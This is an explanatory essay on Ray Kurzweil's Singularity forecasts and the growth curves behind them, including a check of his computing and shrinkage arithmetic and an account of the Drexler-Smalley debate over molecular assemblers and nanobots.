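# Ray Kurzweil's predictions about life after the Singularity and the technologies meant to enable it

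## Who Kurzweil is and what he means by the Singularity

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and computer scientist who expects people to merge with their machines around 2045. He calls the rapid technical change that ends in this merger the Singularity. Most of his inventions involved getting computers to recognise patterns. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he recalled that his company wrote software that could read print in any typeface by looking for shared features, such as those common to every capital A. The company had no good use for it, he said, until he sat next to a blind man on a plane. Their conversation led to a reading machine that scanned a page and spoke it aloud. Stevie Wonder took home the first one in 1976, and his later complaint about thin electronic sounds led to the Kurzweil 250, a 1984 synthesizer that imitated a grand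 piano. A commercial speech recogniser followed in 1987. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012 to work on machine learning and language. He is still there, as "principal researcher and AI visionary" according to Subsense (2026), a brain-interface company that made him an adviser in September. His main books about the future are *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), *How to Create a Mind* (2012) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

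Kurzweil's forecasting grew out of his work as an inventor. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) argues that most inventions fail because they come at the wrong time. To avoid this, he began charting trends in processors, memory and communications in the 1970s so he could design each product for the machines that would exist when it came out. During the 1990s he generalized these trends into the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, improve exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next.

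### Very fast, but finite

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it permanently transforms human life. The word comes from mathematics, where the function y = 1/x grows past any limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. Kurzweil uses this example to explain the term, but he does not claim that anything becomes infinite in 2045, his date for the Singularity, because an exponential curve has a finite value at every date. The break exists only for observers whose own thinking stays at its present speed. Unlike 1/x, the exponential curve has no definite point that marks a singularity, so choosing a date requires deciding how much change is too much to follow.

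In an earlier essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and thinking a thousand times as fast. They could do a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year. They would spend part of that time making themselves smarter still, and at a million times human speed they could do about a century of work in an hour. These figures count only thinking time, so a cell culture or clinical trial would still take as long as it does now unless a simulation could replace it.

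The scientists in the example have mostly nonbiological brains because Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines. He accepts that unenhanced people could not keep up with indefinite acceleration, so he concludes that thinking will move to faster hardware, allowing the acceleration to continue. He expects that there will then be no distinction between human and machine, and that the machines will count as human even where they are not biological.

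Others had the idea before Kurzweil. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly spoke of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In 1965 I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would design a better machine, which would in turn design a better one. Good called this an intelligence explosion and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the word "singularity" in 1983, and in a 1993 paper he tied it to the arrival of entities more intelligent than people. Vinge emphasized that people cannot know what lies past that point, because their models of the world stop working there. On this view the Singularity resembles the event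 horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see.

Kurzweil keeps Good's feedback loop but includes people in it and treats it as a late stage of an acceleration that began with the first living cells. He concedes to Vinge that looking past the horizon is hard, but argues that people have enough power of abstraction to make "meaningful statements" about life on the other side, because the later intelligence will grow out of a civilisation that already consists of people and machines together. He predicts that most experience will move into virtual reality, and that the superior minds will act as devoted servants to anyone who refuses enhancement, using a trivial part of their powers to do so.

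The claim about servants is the one that readers of I. J. Good and Vinge have most reason to doubt. Minds descended from people will not necessarily care about them, and Vinge's reasoning rules out forecasting what vastly more capable minds will want. Kurzweil has not always kept to his 2005 position either. Discussing the 2024 book in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he explained the term through its meaning in physics, as something so far beyond understanding that "we can't even imagine what will happen", which is closer to Vinge's view than to his own in 2005.

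Both meanings are now in use. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic that the Singularity has already begun. Clark was quoting Vinge's sense of the word, in which AI drives science faster than people can follow. The claim is at least arguable in that sense but premature in Kurzweil's, because people have not merged with computers. Musk and Altman also talk about such a merger, but as an eventual necessity.

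### Three revolutions

Kurzweil expects three overlapping revolutions to bring the merger about: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, or GNR. Genetics involves rewriting the instructions that cells run on, with tools such as gene therapy and RNA interference (a way of silencing chosen genes). He argues that it will eventually reach a limit because living things are built from proteins, which lack strength and speed. Nanotechnology is the building of devices at the scale of molecules. Its most important product would be the nanobot, a hypothetical robot the size of a blood cell or smaller that could sense, compute, communicate and act inside the body. Robotics is a misleading label, because Kurzweil mainly uses it to mean strong AI, which is machine intelligence at the human level and beyond. As an example of how the revolutions overlap, nanobots would reverse any ageing that biotechnology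 had not already dealt with.

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, biology, brains, and technology. The fifth is the merger of human intelligence with technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outward from Earth, and Kurzweil calls this the universe waking up.

### The dates

Kurzweil has given dates for most of these developments over a quarter of a century. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, reported that he now expects longevity escape velocity around 2032, when medical progress would add at least one year to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year lived. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) gave the same year, based on a recent interview. In September, the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató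 szerint* that he still expects the merger in 2045, with intelligence growing as much as a millionfold.

He was vaguer about the brain. At a company event covered by Oreskovic (2026) in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, he said the aim is "ultimately" to merge the smartphone with the brain. In a November statement printed in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he described AI as one more way people expand who they are, but named no year.

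| Forecast | Dates, oldest statement first | Moved or stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Kurzweil, 2005: end of the 2020s. Computer History Museum, 2009: 2029. BBC Science Focus, on the 2024 book: 2029 | Stayed |
| Medical nanobots | Kurzweil, 2001: nanobots viable by 2030. Computer History Museum, 2009: blood-cell-sized devices about 2034 | Moved later |
| Brain scanning from inside | Kurzweil, 2001: by 2030. For an understanding of every brain region, Kurzweil, 2005: about 2025; Computer History Museum, 2009: 2029 | The understanding moved later |
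| Neocortex linked to the cloud | Computer History Museum, 2009: about 2034 or after. Oreskovic, 2026: "ultimately" | No firm year in 2026 |
| Longevity escape velocity | BBC Science Focus, on the 2024 book: 2029 to 2035. Gefen, 2026: about 2032 | Stayed inside the range |
| Uploading | Kurzweil, 2001: "ultimately" | Waits on scanning and computing |
| The Singularity | Kurzweil, 2005: before mid-century. BBC Science Focus, on the 2024 book: 2045. itmania.hu, 2026: 2045 | Stayed |

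Kurzweil has kept his two best-known dates. When the museum's interviewer put human-level AI at 2039, Kurzweil corrected the date to 2029, which he says he first gave in 1999. His dates for understanding brains and building small devices have been less consistent. In a 2005 book, he predicted a detailed understanding of every region of the brain within two decades, or by 2025. Four years later, he cited that book for the same prediction but again allowed two decades, which moved the date to 2029.

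### How each part depends on the others

Kurzweil's forecasts build on one another, starting with computing, so a delay in one can delay several others. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010 and desktop-sized machines to have it by 2020, with the software to follow in the mid-2020s. His preferred source for that software was the brain. Engineers would scan it and copy its design, and he thought the most practical scanner would be a swarm of nanobots. If AI strictly required nanobot scans, his dates would conflict, because he predicted AI for 2029 and the nanobots for 2030. The 2001 essay also described another route, in which large artificial neural networks learn from the world's written material. Today's language models were developed in roughly that way, so his AI forecast no longer depends on brain scans.

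In Kurzweil's scheme, AI must then help deliver nanotechnology. Machines that can do engineering much faster than humans would improve their own designs, and control of matter at the molecular level would arrive alongside that cycle. In 2009 he also gave a simpler argument for nanobots. He said technology shrinks a hundredfold in volume every decade, or 100,000-fold in 25 years, which would reduce a pea-sized brain implant to the size of a blood cell.

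Cutting the volume of a pea-sized implant 100,000-fold would not make it as small as a blood cell, because its width would shrink only about 46-fold. An implant 7 millimetres across would end up about 0.15 millimetres wide, some twenty times the width of a red blood cell. At the rate Kurzweil gave, it would reach blood-cell size in the 2050s, after the Singularity it is meant to make possible. Building nanobots by the early 2030s therefore requires a new manufacturing method, because steady shrinking would be too slow.

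Many of Kurzweil's predictions depend on nanobots, or microscopic robots. In the bloodstream, they would destroy disease while it still involved single cells. In the capillaries of the brain, they would record its wiring, produce virtual reality from within the nervous system, and connect the neocortex to computers elsewhere. The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, where Kurzweil locates language and layered, abstract thought. Spread flat, it is about as big as a table napkin, and the skull limits its size in a way that cloud computing is not limited. In practice, merging with machines would mean that machines do a growing share of a person's thinking. Kurzweil expects the machine part to at least double in power each year, which would multiply it about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty, while the biological part stayed the same.

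The last step is uploading, which means recording a particular brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. This requires both the scan and a computer powerful enough to use it. The recording could also serve as a backup. Kurzweil thinks of a person as a pattern of information that persists as the body's particles are replaced, so he can regard a move to other hardware as survival. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose views Fortune printed alongside his, replies that after enough enhancement the person who remains may be someone else.

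Some of the later predictions may not need nanobots. The 2032 forecast for ageing relies on AI that finds drug targets and simulates biology, so it could in principle come true without them, although Gefen notes that most such work is still limited to cells, animals or preliminary human studies. For the brain link, Kurzweil was already arguing in 2003 that nanobots would improve on surgical implants, in a passage that Subsense quotes. The company's own project is more modest. A user would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would steer them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. In September 2026 the company was experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed visitors was a non-working mock-up.

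Uploading is harder to separate from nanobots. In 2001, Kurzweil described other ways to scan a brain, including better scanners outside the skull and slicing a frozen brain layer by layer, but he judged nanobots the most practical way to capture every neural detail that matters.

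## The growth curves behind the dates

Kurzweil gets most of his dates by plotting how fast a technology has improved, extending the curve, and reading off the year in which the technology reaches the level he needs. He assumes the curves will continue because of his law of accelerating returns. He set out the law and its equations in 2001, and readers can check the equations against the figures he published in 2024.

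### How the law works

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns begins with positive feedback. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so each improvement makes the next one easier. Kurzweil sees the same loop in biology, where DNA recorded what had worked and later steps came faster. The first cells took billions of years, the new body plans of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. He treats technology as a continuation of that process.

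Progress in any single method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. Kurzweil argues that a new method takes over as the old one flattens, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. His main evidence is a plot of the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, covering 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines used five methods in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Computing kept getting cheaper after 2019, but mainly on chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Manufacturers now stack memory in layers, but the circuits that do the calculating are still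 mostly flat.

Money adds a second feedback loop, because as computing gets cheaper, people find more uses for it and spend more on improving it. Kurzweil concludes that the growth rate itself must increase. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he said that computing per dollar took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and less than one by the time he spoke. He added that magnetic storage had also doubled every year, although it relies on different physics from transistors.

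Kurzweil's equations use V for computing power per dollar, W for knowledge of how to build computers, and t for time. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Combining the two gives a simple exponential, in which V always takes the same time to double:

V = V₀e^(kt), where k = ab

He then adds spending, which grows exponentially at its own rate g, and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to spending multiplied by V. The solution is a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking:

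V = V₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

Kurzweil's own algebra goes wrong here. He writes the result as one power raised to another, which simplifies to an exponent in t², so the growth rate would rise only in a straight line. His dates do not depend on the slip, because they come from a separate formula that he fitted to the historical machines. That one is a true double exponential. With cps standing for calculations per second, it reads:

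log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Kurzweil also applies the law to progress as a whole. He wrote that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, because the rate doubles every decade. That total depends on counting each whole decade at the rate reached by its end. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. A more serious problem is that progress in general has no unit, so nobody can measure whether it doubled. Computing is the fairest test of the law because it does have a unit.

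### From a curve to a date

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The base-10 logarithm of that number is 16.3, so the formula reaches it when 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) equals 4.55, late in 2023. The formula gives 2049 for the combined capacity of all human brains, which he assumed to number ten billion. Kurzweil published both dates, but elsewhere in the same essay he predicted that personal computers would match one brain "by around 2020", and he repeated that date in his 2005 book.

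Computing has improved more slowly than Kurzweil's 2001 formula predicted. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he reported that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. That is a doubling about every sixteen months, which matches the figure he gives elsewhere in the book. The formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period, with the doubling time falling to eleven months by the end. Computing per dollar has kept growing exponentially, as he said it would, but his own numbers no longer show the growth rate rising.

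Over 25 years, doubling every sixteen months multiplies a quantity about 440,000 times, while doubling every year multiplies it about 34 million times. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), Kurzweil expected the power of information technology to multiply a billionfold in 25 years, so he was counting on growth to accelerate beyond yearly doubling.

Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing by about 2020, but by his own estimate of the brain's capacity, it did not. He writes that a dollar now buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959, when a DEC PDP-1 computer could do about 100,000 operations per second. The PDP-1 sold for around $120,000, or roughly $1.2 million in 2023 money. These figures imply that $1,000 bought about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2023, some 150 times too few. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, the gap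 closes around 2033. Kurzweil's estimate already allowed for the less demanding arithmetic that neural networks can use, so that does not reduce the shortfall. If the brain's capacity were a hundredth of his estimate, the forecast would have come true about four years late.

Kurzweil did not think that errors of this size mattered much. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that fine structures inside neurons perform quantum computing, which would make the brain far harder to imitate. Kurzweil saw no evidence for this, but he calculated that if the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he had assumed, the delay would be about 9 years. Each further factor of a thousand would add slightly less, because he assumed that the doubling time would keep getting shorter. With a fixed doubling time, each factor of a thousand would add the same delay, about ten doubling times.

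| Extra computing needed | Delay according to Kurzweil in 2001 | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 9 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 1 million times | 17 years | 27 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion times | 24 years | 40 years | 60 years |

The sixteen-month column uses the rate in Kurzweil's 2024 book, and the two-year column shows what would happen if growth in computing per dollar slowed to the pace of Moore's law. At either rate, growth would no longer make up for a large mistake about the brain within a couple of decades.

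At the slower rate, with computing power per dollar doubling every sixteen months from its 2023 level, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of all human brains in about 2077, not 2049. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil chose 2045 for the Singularity using a similar calculation that also counted how much money the world would spend. He puts corporate investment in AI at $189 billion in 2022, thirteen times the level of a decade earlier. That spending lets large companies build more powerful systems than the price curve alone would allow, but it does not give someone with $1,000 the same power.

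### Shrinking machines

Nanobots depend on a different curve. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that both electronic and mechanical technology were shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 per linear dimension per decade. Over thirty years, that rate gives a reduction of 5.6³, or about 176 times. A device 1 millimetre across in 2000 would be about 6 micrometres across in 2030, the year he gave for nanobots. That is roughly the size of a red blood cell. The 1-millimetre starting size is only an illustration, because Kurzweil named no starting device. A device that began at 1 centimetre would need another 13 years to become that small. In 2009 he quoted a slower rate, a hundredfold reduction in volume per decade, which works out at a factor of 4.6 per linear dimension.

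The figure of 5.6 is almost exactly what Moore's law gives for transistors. If the number on a chip of fixed size doubles every two years, it rises 32-fold in a decade, and the width of each transistor falls by a factor of 5.7, the square root of 32. Other components have shrunk more slowly. The accelerometers that sense a phone's tilt went from about 5 millimetres across in 2000 to about 1 millimetre in 2024, but Kurzweil's rate would have made them about sixty times smaller. Medtronic's Micra, a pacemaker that fits inside the heart and reached American patients in 2016, has less than a tenth of the volume of a conventional one, which makes it only about 2.4 times smaller in each dimension.

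In the laboratory, motors have shrunk much faster than Kurzweil's rate. Researchers at Berkeley ran a silicon motor about a tenth of a millimetre across in 1988, and in 2003 another Berkeley group built one less than a micrometre across on a carbon nanotube. But these were single parts that took their power from outside. A working robot also needs energy, sensing and communication, and some of these get harder to provide as it shrinks. A battery made 176 times smaller in every dimension has only about a five-millionth of its original volume, and its stored energy falls with it. A trend in transistors is therefore poor evidence for when a complete robot will be built.

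### Will the curves bend?

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's name for a generalisation from charts. A reviewer of his 1999 book in The New York Review of Books remarked that he had invented both this law and the broader "Law of Time and Chaos" from which he derived it. Its status as a generalisation matters because no law of physics guarantees that a new method will appear whenever an old one runs out.

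The physicist Paul Davies, reviewing the 2005 book in *Nature*, objected that exponential growth never lasts, often because resources run short. Kurzweil had already considered this in 2001. He agreed that rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food and space, but he thinks technology draws on resources that are much harder to exhaust. These are its own growing stock of tools and the variety of its surroundings, which includes human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computing, but he does not expect anyone to reach it this century.

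An earlier forecast based on a growth curve like this one went wrong. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how quickly coal extraction was doubling. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The trend in coal was real, but Adams mistakenly treated it as a measure of progress in general.

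Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts growth for a living, has put the case against endless exponentials in numbers. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the rule that natural growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what remains. This produces the logistic curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Far below the ceiling, the curve is nearly exponential. It differs from an exponential by 15% when the quantity reaches about 13% of its ceiling, which Modis takes as the point where people can tell the two apart. He concludes that a trend which still looks exponential but already seriously affects society will stop at about seven times its present level. Allowing for the histories of American oil, world population and transistor counts, he raises the factor to at most 14. Modis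 answers Kurzweil's chain of S-curves by arguing that the small curves are part of a larger S-curve, which also flattens.

Modis is right that no physical quantity grows forever, and that the "knee" where Kurzweil sees an exponential turn upward is an illusion, since it moves with the graph's scale. But Modis has judged the ceilings poorly. Computing per dollar has risen 11,200-fold since 2005, far beyond a factor of 14. He expected transistor counts to grow less than eightfold from their level in 2012, when Intel's newest server chip had 3.1 billion. Nvidia's H100, admittedly a different kind of processor, had 80 billion in 2022. He also expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but it has not. American oil production, another of his examples, passed its 1970 peak in 2018 after drillers adopted fracking, the sort of new method that Kurzweil's argument relies on.

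In a test that counts more strongly against Kurzweil, Modis calculated that if major historical milestones really followed an exponential pattern, 2025 alone should have contained more of them than the whole twentieth century. It is hard to believe that it did, although the count depends on who chooses the milestones.

IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* gives a different account of the same history. The growth rate stays roughly steady within an era, then suddenly jumps to between 60 and 250 times its previous level, as it did with farming and again with industry. Another jump could come, perhaps even soon, but extending the present curve would not reveal its date, because growth before a jump looks ordinary.

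### From computing to everything else

Even a perfect forecast of computing would not establish how fast other fields will advance. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made this point in 2011 in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They described a "complexity brake": the further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They argued that insights into the brain therefore arrive irregularly, unlike improvements in computer chips.

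Kurzweil's equations can express the brake. He assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, V. If harder problems make that rate proportional only to the square root of V, then V rises as t², and each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth therefore depends on his assumption of proportionality, which Allen and Greaves reject.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen did not appear to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. That essay contains an answer on complexity. Kurzweil argued that the human genome holds about a billion bytes, or around a hundred million without the repetition, so the brain's initial design cannot be more complicated than that. This limits the length of the design's description, but a short description can still be very hard to understand. Kurzweil adds that experience then increases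 the brain's complexity more than ten-million-fold.

Allen's argument has held up better for brains than for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he saw three ways to get the necessary software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create an equivalent from scratch. Language models came roughly from the third approach, without a detailed understanding of the brain. Kurzweil's later steps can't be achieved that way, because they require people to scan, connect and repair actual brains and bodies.

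Kurzweil expects biology to become an information technology, improving at something like the pace of computing once researchers can read living things as data and design changes in software. His best example is DNA sequencing. He says the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997% since 2005. That makes it roughly 33,000 times cheaper, an even bigger gain than in computing per dollar.

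Medicine has advanced far more slowly. Cheap sequencing lets doctors diagnose many rare genetic diseases and match some cancer drugs to a patient's tumour. But the US Food and Drug Administration approved 20 new drugs in 2005 and 55 in 2023, less than a threefold increase. The neuroscientist David Linden had anticipated this problem. He accused Kurzweil of confusing the collection of biological data with biological insight, and thought the data might grow exponentially while insight grew only linearly.

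Kurzweil has already missed one date by extending a medical trend as if it were a computing trend. In *The Singularity*, a 2001 interview, he said that life expectancy had grown by a few days a year in the eighteenth century, a few weeks a year in the nineteenth, and more than a hundred days a year by the time of the interview. He expected the gain to exceed one year per year within a decade. He now expects that around 2032, about twenty years later than he first predicted.

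AI might break the pattern by supplying insight as well as data. Kurzweil thinks this has started and that neural networks are making medical discoveries by simulating biology. Most of that work on ageing is still at an early stage.

Faster discovery would not remove the slower steps of medicine. A computer can test millions of candidate molecules against a model in a day, but researchers still have to find out whether the chosen molecule keeps people healthy for longer, and hospitals have to be willing to use it.

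## Building things atom by atom

Kurzweil expects molecular assemblers to make nanobots. These hypothetical machines would build objects by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions. In 2003 he expected people to be using molecular assembly to fight disease and poverty by the 2020s. Nobody has built a general assembler, and scientists still disagree about whether anyone can. Researchers can place single atoms, but only slowly and on a few kinds of surface.

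### One bond at a time

In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1959) told the American Physical Society that he knew of no physical principle against moving matter atom by atom. If a chemist wrote down the structure of a substance, a physicist could in principle make it by putting each atom where the chemist said. He imagined reaching that scale with factories that built smaller factories.

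K. Eric Drexler turned Feynman's suggestion into an engineering proposal in two books, *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992). According to Kurzweil's *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), Drexler combined Feynman's idea with John von Neumann's description of a robot that picks components from a "sea of parts" and builds a copy of itself. In Drexler's version, the parts are atoms and fragments of molecules.

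In ordinary solution chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid and collide at every angle. Chemists get the product they want by choosing ingredients that tend to react at the right spot. Drexler proposed to replace the drifting with a robot arm, a technique he calls mechanosynthesis. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, reproduced his picture of one such reaction, which adds carbon to a growing object:

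1. The tip of the arm carries a carbon atom with unused bonds, which makes it highly reactive.
2. The arm lowers this atom onto a strained double bond in the object, and the atom inserts itself there without needing any extra energy.
3. The carbon now has bonds to both the object and the tip. The arm twists by 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond to the tip.
4. The arm pulls away and breaks the other half, leaving the carbon behind.

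Other tips would prepare the site. Hydrogen atoms usually cover a finished diamond surface, so a tool must remove one before another tool can add carbon there. Drexler designed a tip for this that ends in a bare carbon atom, which would hold hydrogen more tightly than diamond does.

Drexler calculated that well-chosen reactions could run at about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. They would need to be that reliable because, if an arm averaged one mistake per billion placements, only about 37% of machines that took a billion placements to build would be free of mistakes.

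### Forty doublings

A single assembler arm would be far too slow to make anything people could see. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist and the best-known critic of assemblers, allowed that one might place up to a billion atoms a second (*Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Scientific American, 2001). The British physicist Richard Jones writes in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (2008) that a human cell contains about 10¹⁴ atoms, so building one cell at that rate would take 28 hours. Jones puts a pancreas at 80 billion cells or more, which would take a single assembler about 250 million years.

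A trillion assemblers working side by side would need just over two hours. Someone would first have to make them, and the only cheap way anyone has suggested is to have assemblers build one another. Starting from one, 40 doublings would produce about 1.1 trillion. If each contains a billion atoms and places a million a second, the pace Drexler proposed, each doubling would take about 17 minutes and all 40 would take about 11 hours. At that slower pace, the trillion assemblers would need three months for the pancreas, but ten more doublings would cut the time to about two hours.

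These calculations leave out power, waste heat, raw materials and mistakes, but they explain why the plans keep including self-replication and why people fear it might run out of control. By 2003 Drexler had moved away from free-roaming replicators and was describing a nanofactory, a desktop box in which fixed machines pass small parts along conveyors to larger machines. One nanofactory could still build another, so their number could double in the same way.

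### Kurzweil's tabletop factory

Kurzweil describes the assembler as a tabletop unit that could make any physically possible product, given the software for it. His examples include computers, clothes and cooked meals. Larger units or modular construction would produce furniture, cars and houses. Inside the tabletop unit, trillions of one-armed robots would work in a near vacuum, behind walls of diamond-like material. For the robots' computers, he favoured a mechanical design by Drexler that used molecular locks instead of transistors. Each lock would occupy five cubic nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and switch 20 billion times a second.

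A central store would broadcast the same instruction to every robot. Each robot's small memory would block some instructions and fill in the details of others, so that neighbouring robots could make different parts. Kurzweil considers this safer than biology, where almost every cell carries its complete instructions, because an operator could stop all the robots by ending the broadcast.

Kurzweil put the cost of any product at "pennies per pound", roughly the price of its raw materials, with the rest of its value in the design. This estimate depends on assemblers costing almost nothing because they copy themselves. It also depends on cheap feedstock of very consistent quality, since the first assemblers he envisioned could not use just any source of carbon.

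Kurzweil also took up utility fog, an idea from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall. The fog would consist of microscopic robots, or foglets, each with a body about a hundredth of a millimetre wide and twelve telescoping arms. Each foglet would span about a tenth of a millimetre with its arms extended, and a cubic metre would hold roughly a trillion of them. By gripping their neighbours' arms and extending or retracting their own, foglets could flow like a liquid, form a solid chair or hang almost unnoticed in the air. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expected foglets to be in common use by 2049.

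Foglets would not have to do any chemistry. They could copy the shape and firmness of an apple, but nobody could eat the copy. Making foglets would require assemblers, because no factory today could make a trillion working robots for every cubic metre of fog.

### Fingers, enzymes and water

In a 2001 article, Smalley argued that such robots would never arrive. A chemical bond depends on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby, so he reasoned that an assembler could insert one atom correctly only if it also controlled the neighbouring atoms, with a separate arm for each. The arms, which are also made of atoms, would not all fit in the reaction space, which is about a nanometre across. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the arm carrying it and often could not be released in the right place.

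Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. The arm he proposed would position a reactive molecule whose atoms already hold one another in place. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without a finger for every atom. So do ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins. Kurzweil added that most designs since Drexler's had used a single probe.

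The fat fingers objection therefore fails against Drexler's design, but the sticky fingers objection still applies in a weaker form. Each step needs a tip that holds its cargo firmly enough to carry it and loosely enough to release it. Drexler's twist and pull would solve this problem for one reaction, but a general assembler would need a solution for every reaction it used.

Smalley then addressed the comparison with enzymes. He asked where an assembler that used enzymes would get them and how it would detect damaged ones. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they cannot build anything that water destroys, and living things make no silicon crystals, steel or copper. He concluded that an assembler would either work in water and make a limited range of products, or work dry and rely on a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

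Richard Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water. Kurzweil cited 1984 experiments by Zaks and Klibanov in which enzymes worked in organic solvents, and noted that some enzymes can act on vapours. Enzymes can also be altered to catalyse new reactions. In 2016 Frances Arnold's group at Caltech used directed evolution to produce one that joins carbon to silicon, a bond that no known organism makes. But adding silicon to a small molecule is still far from growing a silicon chip.

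Drexler himself replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, and keeping everything else away would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his last letter, Smalley granted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path out of a vast number of possible ones. Drexler had said that engineers could change the conditions or pick another product. Smalley expected the reactions that worked reliably to make "a very, very short list".

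That was Smalley's best argument, and only experiments could settle it. A few workable reactions would not show that an assembler could make nearly anything, but Smalley had no proof that only a few reactions would work.

Kurzweil published his own contribution on 1 December 2003, the date of the magazine issue that carried the letters. He sided with Drexler and accused Smalley of assuming that whatever does not exist today must be impossible, as sceptics had once done about aeroplanes and chess computers. This was unfair to Smalley, who had given a chemical reason. Kurzweil also overstated his evidence. He wrote that researchers had "extensively confirmed" the hydrogen-removing tip, but the studies he cited were mainly computer calculations. He did cite some real experiments, including one in which Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee formed a single chemical bond with a microscope tip. He also cited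 molecular motors of 58 and 78 atoms, which chemists had made by ordinary synthesis, without an assembler.

Kurzweil called life the "ultimate existence proof" that things could be built atom by atom. Cells do prove that molecular machines can build complicated things, but they use soft, flexible parts in water. Kurzweil wanted stiff, dry machines thousands of times faster and stronger.

### Machines that never stop shaking

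Jones drew the opposite lesson from cells. He thinks Drexler's machines break no physical law, but in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) he called that approach "the least likely to deliver results". He argued that familiar engineering works worse as it shrinks. Molecules constantly bombard a nanoscale part, so it jiggles and flexes. Surfaces that touch tend to stick. Water's resistance is so strong relative to the part's tiny momentum that a miniature submarine could not coast.

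This shaking interferes with gears, which need close tolerances, but cells use it. Random motion brings proteins together until matching surfaces meet and bind, which is how many cell structures assemble themselves. Many of the cell's motors work by changing shape. Jones therefore expected useful nanomachines to copy biology. The particles that carried messenger RNA in Covid vaccines fit his expectation, since they assemble themselves from fatty molecules.

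Jones later set out his doubts as research problems in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. Some small diamond clusters turn partly into a graphite-like material at the surface, so a tiny diamond gear might not keep its designed shape. Simulations of sliding diamond had shown more friction than *Nanosystems* assumed. Drexler had calculated that the tip of an arm would wobble by less than the width of an atom, but Jones pointed out that the arm's mountings would wobble too. In a discussion under his post *Coming soon (or not)*, he noted that cooling with liquid nitrogen only halves the size of the vibrations.

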